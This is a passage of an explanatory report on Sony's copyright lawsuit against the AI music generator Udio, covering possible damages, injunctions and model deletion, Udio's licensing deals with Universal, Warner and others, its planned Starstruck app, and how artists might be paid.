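| Cox verdict, 2019, later overturned | $99,830 | $3.0 billion |

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Cox* doesn't help Udio, because Sony accuses Udio of making the copies itself. The verdict still shows that a jury may award a very large sum per work when it finds that a company infringed wilfully.

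### Could Udio pay?

Udio announced $10 million in funding when it launched in April 2024. It may have raised more since, and it has subscription revenue, but its accounts are private. With only its launch funding, it could pay $200 a recording but not $750.

Even at the Anthropic settlement's price of $3,000 a work, Udio would owe $90 million, which would be a heavy burden. To collect that much, it would need about 750,000 people to pay $10 a month for a year, before covering any costs. Anthropic could afford its settlement. Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, reports that Sony's and Warner's music publishers called the $1.5 billion total too small to deter a company valued at $2 trillion.

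A multibillion-dollar judgment would therefore probably bankrupt Udio long before Sony collected it. Complete Music Update notes that the threat of one is more useful to Sony in negotiations.

Sony might also try to collect from Udio's founders or investors. In *MP3tunes*, the founder, Michael Robertson, was personally liable for infringement because he controlled the company, provided nearly all its funding and stood to gain from the copying. Sony's "John Doe" placeholders could allow a similar claim. But Sony hasn't named a founder or investor, and merely investing in a company doesn't make someone liable for its infringement.

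Udio could also have to pay Sony's legal fees. A judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's fees, and both sides have asked for this. In *Bryant*, the court gave substantial weight to whether the losing side's position was unreasonable, and it refused the songwriters their fees even though they had won. The legal uncertainty about AI training makes a fee award less likely for either side.

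### Actual losses and Udio's profits

Instead of statutory damages, Sony can ask for the money it lost plus any profits Udio made from the infringement, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice. In the Second Circuit, a copyright owner's loss can include the fee a willing buyer would have paid for a licence. Udio's deals with other music companies would be evidence of that fee, but their prices are confidential.

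To claim Udio's profits, Sony would only have to prove Udio's gross revenue. Udio would then have to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from something other than Sony's recordings, such as its software or other companies' music.

In an invented example, Udio earns $40 million and proves $30 million in costs. If a court attributes a tenth of the remaining $10 million to Sony's recordings, Sony gets $1 million, or about $33 a recording, which is less than the $200 statutory minimum for innocent infringement. If Udio has never made a profit, there may be no profits to award. Sony is therefore likely to choose statutory damages for every recording that qualifies, unless Udio's confidential licence fees turn out to be very high.

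### What could a court order Udio to stop doing?

Sony also wants an injunction, a court order against further infringement. The request covers all of Sony's protected recordings, not just the 30,117 on the list, so an order could also bar Udio from infringing unlisted recordings.

To get an injunction, Sony would have to show that it faces harm that money can't repair, that an order would be fair to both sides and that it wouldn't hurt the public interest. Udio argues that damages would be enough. Sony's own fair use argument supports this to some extent, because if there is a working market for training licences, a court can put a price on Udio's copying. Sony can reply that a licence also lets it and its artists choose who uses their music and on what terms, and that a later payment doesn't restore that choice.

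An order to stop copying would prevent Udio from downloading more Sony recordings or training new models on the files it has already stored, but it might not stop Udio from running its current models. If a finished model contains no copies of Sony's recordings, as Udio says, generating a new track doesn't copy them again. Section 114(b) also allows imitations of recordings, so a court couldn't ban them on the basis of copyright in the recordings.

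Sony doesn't specifically ask the court to order Udio's models destroyed. But it asks for any relief needed to prevent infringement, and section 503 allows a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies and equipment that can reproduce them. Ordering Udio to delete its stored recordings would be a straightforward use of this power once they were no longer needed as evidence. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated book files, but not its Claude models.

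To have a model destroyed, Sony would probably need to prove that it contains copies of recordings or can reproduce them. The Munich court accepted a related argument about song lyrics in its ruling against OpenAI. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the court also found memorisation in Suno's model and largely upheld GEMA's claims on 31 July 2026. A US court would have to decide this under US statute, and evidence that a model had memorised a few hits might not justify destroying the whole model.

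Deleting models has some American precedent, although not in copyright. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, after the company had misled users about how it used the technology. Everalbum settled, so no court tested the remedy.

If Udio had to withdraw its current models, the safest course would be to train a replacement without Sony's music. Udio couldn't simply delete the influence of Sony's recordings from the current models, because training spreads the influence of each recording across the whole model. Udio's licences with Universal, Warner and others make a replacement possible if they cover the new model.

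## Why did Universal and Warner license Udio while Sony went on suing?

Universal and Warner dropped their claims in return for licence income and a large say in Udio's next product. Sony hasn't explained publicly why it has not made a similar deal, or whether Udio has offered one. Its chairman says AI companies must get licences before they launch, which Udio failed to do, but Universal and Warner settled despite having the same grievance. Universal, despite licensing Udio, is still suing the AI company Suno alongside Sony. Only Warner has settled with both AI companies.

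### Six deals in eight months

Udio announced its first deal with a major label, Universal, on 29 October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) described a "compensatory legal settlement" and separate licences for its recordings and its songs, although the lawsuit had concerned only recordings. The companies did not disclose the sums, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

Warner Music Group (2025) followed on 19 November with a deal that also covers both recordings and songs. Unlike Universal, Warner didn't mention compensation for past copying, though it may have received some.

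Udio had signed four more deals by June 2026. In its August answer to Sony, Udio confirmed that all six agreements include licensing terms, Music Business Worldwide reports.

| Partner | Date | Music covered | Main public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 29 October 2025 | Recordings and songs | Settlement payment, a new model trained on licensed music, no downloads |
| Warner | 19 November 2025 | Recordings and songs | End of the lawsuit, a closed service, credit and pay for artists who take part |
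| Merlin | January 2026 | Independent labels' recordings | None |
| Kobalt | April 2026 | Songs | Higher pay for songwriters than from ordinary streaming |
| Believe | By 19 May 2026 | Recordings it distributes | None |
| National Music Publishers' Association | June 2026 | Songs | Equal value for songs and recordings in AI training |

Music Business Worldwide reports that David Israelite, who runs the publishers' association, said its deal was the first to "value songs and sound recordings equally" in AI training. Streaming services usually pay several times as much for a recording as for the song. If equal treatment became normal, record labels would get a smaller share of AI licence fees than they get of streaming revenue. That might make a label hesitate to license, but nobody has reported it as Sony's reason, and Sony owns a large music publisher that would benefit.

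### The end of downloads

Udio disabled downloads on the day it announced the Universal deal. Sanchez told users in *A New Era of Music* that the change was "a significant sacrifice" but necessary for the new service. Subscribers got 1,200 extra credits and a one-time bonus of 1,000.

The deal turned Udio into a "walled garden", a service where users can play AI-made tracks but can't take them elsewhere. People who had paid to make music could no longer put new tracks on streaming services or use them in their own videos. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who called the removal of the download button "absolutely unbelievable".

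Udio partly relented that weekend, offering users 48 hours from the morning of Monday 3 November to save tracks they had already made. Many paying users seem to have left anyway. WBUR (2026) described an "exodus", though Udio has not published subscriber numbers that would show its size.

### Starstruck, the licensed service

Udio's licensed service has a name, Starstruck, but had apparently not launched by early December 2026. Hu, in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, described it in May after obtaining a recording of a private webinar that Udio held with Kobalt. The app will have four modes:

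- Cover makes another artist's version of a song, with the original words and music.
- Reimagine keeps the words but sets them to new music, as if a different artist had written the song.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- Create puts a user's own lyrics into a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style.

Users will have to choose a particular artist and song, and only artists and songwriters who have opted in will be available. Udio plans two subscription tiers, each with a monthly cap on creations. Every creation is supposed to earn royalties for the chosen artist, the songwriter and their companies.

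Hu gives the hypothetical example of a Taylor Swift song covered in the style of Charli XCX. Sanchez told the webinar that such a recording would belong to whoever holds the rights for the participating artist, probably Charli XCX's label in this case. The fan who made it would not own it. Udio may have to establish this ownership in its contracts, because US copyright law protects only works with a human author.

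The royalties depend on which artists users choose, not on which recordings trained the model. In a 19 May interview, which appears in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*, Sanchez compared a model to a child who learns to recognise music through repeated exposure. He said it made no sense to assign percentages of a new track to particular training recordings. Unless the licence also pays for training, artists whom no user selects would therefore earn nothing from these creations, even if their music helped train the model.

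Udio plans to keep tracks inside the app by encrypting its streams, putting an inaudible watermark in every track, and supplying fingerprints that let streaming services block uploads. The fingerprints will work only if other companies agree to check them.

Udio has already started on the encryption. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reported in July that Udio had adopted Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's copy-protection systems. These normally encrypt the media itself, so they are closer to DVD encryption than YouTube's rolling cipher is. Even so, it is awkward for Udio to defend its ripping of YouTube while paying for technology to stop people ripping its streams.

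Universal and Warner both said the licensed service would arrive in 2026. On 10 September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described the service as under development, and no report of a launch had emerged by early December.

Few people listen to music on Udio's existing website. Hu found in May that Udio's top trending tracks got about 100 plays a month, while Suno's regularly passed 200,000. Hu blames the walled garden, which prevents people from sharing what they make. This is probably part of the reason, but Suno also has far more customers, with 2 million paying subscribers in February 2026. Figures from before and after Udio banned downloads would be better evidence of the ban's effect.

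Starstruck may find a small but enthusiastic market. Hu cites a report by the research firm MIDiA, which found that only 6% of consumers in four English-speaking countries use AI music generators each month. But 68% of those users pay for a music subscription, compared with 36% of all consumers.

Udio will face competition, including from its own licensors. In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a remix service with the AI audio company ElevenLabs, also limited to artists who take part. Spotify, which has more than 290 million paying subscribers, has been hinting at a similar feature.

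### What the two majors gained

Angelo (2026) points out in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* that licensing turns companies that labels were suing into paying customers. This is especially appealing with Udio, which probably couldn't pay a large court judgment. Universal and Warner can instead collect royalties for as long as the new service makes money.

Universal and Warner also gained more control over Udio's output than a court would probably have given them, because Udio agreed by contract to keep all its tracks inside the service, even those that lawfully imitate the sound of existing recordings.

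Universal cares more about this restriction than Warner does. Warner licensed Suno in November 2025 on terms that still let users download their songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*. Universal is still suing Suno, and its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, has cited Suno's lack of interest in a walled garden as an issue in that dispute. Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* reports that Nash wants to work with as many AI music companies as possible, provided Universal gets a "seat at the table".

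Sanchez agrees with Universal about control, at least for now. He said most artists and rights holders needed "a highly controlled ecosystem" before they would be comfortable with the technology. He also suggested that users might be able to take some music out of Udio in two to five years, if everyone involved accepts it. Udio seems to see this restriction as necessary to get licences today, rather than as permanent.

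### What Sony says and what observers infer

In 2025, when Sony joined Spotify and the other major labels in a plan for AI products, Sony Music Group chairman Rob Stringer called "direct licensing in advance of launching new products" the only appropriate approach. He also told investors that year that Sony would share all its AI revenues with artists and songwriters, whether the money came from training or from output.

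Sony does license AI companies. It has an agreement with Spotify, and ETCentric's *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music* (2025) reports that the major labels signed with Klay, an AI streaming start-up, in November 2025. Stringer's claim to have "actively engaged with" more than 800 companies doesn't show how many took a licence, because it covers work on detecting AI-made music and improving metadata as well as product development.

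Udio did not meet Stringer's condition when it launched in 2024. Asked in May 2026 why Udio hadn't obtained licences first, Sanchez replied that "it was important to demonstrate that this technology existed" and that it had a market. Sony presumably thinks the licences should have come first. But Stringer's condition doesn't prevent a deal over Starstruck, Udio's new app, for which it is seeking licences in advance. Sony could license the app and settle its claims about the old service at the same time, as Universal and Warner did.

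In its second complaint, Sony says it aims to preserve people's incentive to create, Ross reports in *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*. Sony adds that this does not require "stunting technological innovation", so it isn't asking for an end to AI music.

Music Business Worldwide has suggested that Sony is betting that a court ruling will set the standard for the industry. Other observers see the second suit as a way to get better terms from Udio. Sony has confirmed neither view.

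The second explanation fits the size of the new lawsuit better. Sony could have obtained a ruling on fair use with the 333 recordings in the 2024 case. Adding 30,117 more does little to clarify the law, but it multiplies the money at stake, which increases the pressure to settle. Sony also had an ordinary legal reason to file, because the three-year time limit was approaching. It may want both a precedent and a better price.

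Starstruck gives Sony further bargaining power because Starstruck's users must choose real artists. A service that generates generic pop can work without Sony's catalogue, but fans of Beyoncé and Harry Styles will want those artists' voices. Sony also loses little by waiting, because few people listen to music on Udio and the licensed service is apparently not yet earning royalties for anyone.

The main risk for Sony is that it loses on fair use and has to negotiate without the threat of billions in damages.

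No public report of talks between Sony and Udio had emerged by early December. In May, Sanchez declined to discuss the dispute because of the litigation, saying only that partnership with the music industry was fundamental to Udio's business. On 7 December, Boles still described Sony as the only major label suing Udio. The companies could be negotiating privately, since settlement talks are usually confidential.

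### Does Sony misuse its copyrights?

Udio argues that Sony cannot enforce its copyrights because the labels have used them to suppress competition. In its April 2026 answer, which Music Business Worldwide covered in *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*, Udio accuses the labels of activities that "extend an unlawful monopoly" over making and selling music. It used the same wording in its August answer to the second lawsuit.

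Judges developed the copyright misuse defence to stop owners from using a copyright to control something it doesn't cover. If the defence succeeds, the owner keeps the copyright but can't enforce it until the misuse and its effects have ended. Sony could therefore lose its infringement claims over every affected recording, even if Udio's copying was not fair use.

The leading case on copyright misuse is *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990). Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes, and its standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. A rival copied the program and tried to hide the copying, but the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright. It refused even though the rival had never signed that licence, so a defendant can rely on misuse without being a victim of it.

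In *Practice Management v. American Medical Association* (1997), the Ninth Circuit accepted the copyright misuse defence because the association had licensed its medical billing codes to a government agency on condition that the agency not use a competing system.

Record companies have faced the defence before. In 2002 a California judge let the file-sharing service Napster investigate whether the major labels had misused their copyrights through joint ventures for selling music online. One venture's contract had limited Napster's ability to license music directly from the labels. Napster filed for bankruptcy a few months later, before the court decided whether this was misuse.

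These cases involved specific contracts that restricted competition. Udio makes its accusation only "on information and belief", and the passages quoted by Music Business Worldwide don't identify any such contract. A copyright owner doesn't normally commit misuse by refusing a licence or suing over copying. Courts seldom accept the defence, and the Second Circuit has apparently never squarely decided whether it exists in New York.

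Udio's best example of copyright misuse may be its settlements with Universal and Warner. The two labels secured a ban on taking even lawful soundalikes out of Udio, which looks a little like using a copyright to control something outside its scope. But Sony wasn't a party to those agreements, and Udio's chief executive has said he isn't apologising for this "walled garden".

Evidence that the major labels had agreed among themselves which AI companies to license, and on what terms, would help Udio much more. Their public actions suggest they had not, since Universal, Warner and Sony have each taken a different approach to Udio and Suno.

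### Who gets the money?

Artists and songwriters are supposed to share the money, but the companies haven't published the split. Universal's artists will receive money from both the settlement and the licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Music Connection reports that those who opt in will be paid for training as well as for output.

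Warner promises credit and payment, and says artists can choose whether to allow the use of their voices, and songwriters the use of their compositions. Its announcement does not make clear whether they also have a choice about training. An artist might be able to stay out of Starstruck while Warner still licenses the same artist's recordings to train the model.

Kobalt gave its songwriters a slightly clearer promise. Its chief digital officer, Bob Bruderman, told them at the April webinar that they would earn "significantly more" than under the usual streaming arrangements. How much they actually earn will depend on whether people use the app.

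Stringer promised to "share all revenues" with artists, but under a typical recording contract, the label keeps part of the income and puts the artist's share toward any unpaid advance. Unless Sony waives that repayment for AI income, some artists could be credited with royalties but receive no cash.

Session musicians have even less certainty, because the Universal and Warner announcements promise money to artists and songwriters without mentioning the players hired for a recording. A musicians' union has sued Warner over an AI deal, and Warner has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to a headline Ross links to. Warner has deals with both Udio and Suno, so the headline alone doesn't establish which deal the union is challenging. The case could still affect Udio if the court finds that labels need musicians' consent to license recordings for AI.

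Many independent artists have no deal. The licences with Merlin, Believe and Kobalt cover only the music those companies represent, so a musician who uploads songs to YouTube without a label or distributor gets nothing from them. Boles sees Zachary Bishop's lawsuit in Iowa as a test of that gap. Besides the *Justice* case, a second proposed class action against Udio is pending in New York. David Woulard and nine others filed it in Illinois, and it moved to New York in August 2026.

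### Does a licensed model excuse the old one?

A licence from Universal covers only Universal's music, so it doesn't excuse copying Sony's. Retiring a model doesn't undo the copying done to train it. To be clear of the claims, Udio needs a release from each copyright owner, a court ruling in its favour, or the time limit for suing to run out.

Universal and Warner settled their claims, but the public information about the Merlin and Believe deals doesn't show whether those deals also cover past copying. If they cover only future use, some independent labels might still be able to sue over the original models.

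Udio also kept its existing service running while it built the new one. Universal and Warner agreed to this on the condition that users' tracks stayed on Udio's platform, but Sony did not agree. Udio could therefore still be earning subscription income from models it allegedly built with Sony's recordings, which makes it harder to treat the dispute as only about past conduct.

How much Starstruck relies on those models depends on how Udio builds it. Universal says the new technology will train on authorised and licensed music. If Udio trains it from scratch on that music alone, Sony will have little basis for an infringement claim over the new model. If Udio starts from an old model's parameters, or trains on tracks an old model generated, Sony could argue that the new model still benefits from unlicensed copying.

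A licensed model may not end a dispute, as Suno has found. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno agreed in its Warner settlement to retire its earlier models. Sony and Universal sued over the replacement, v6, within days of its launch in September 2026.

Replacing the old models would still reduce the harm that some court orders could do to Udio. Bishop, for example, wants Udio to destroy model weights (another name for parameters) if they derive from his music and destroying them is necessary to stop the infringement. Such an order could shut down Udio's current service but would do little damage to its new app, Starstruck, if the app no longer depended on those weights.
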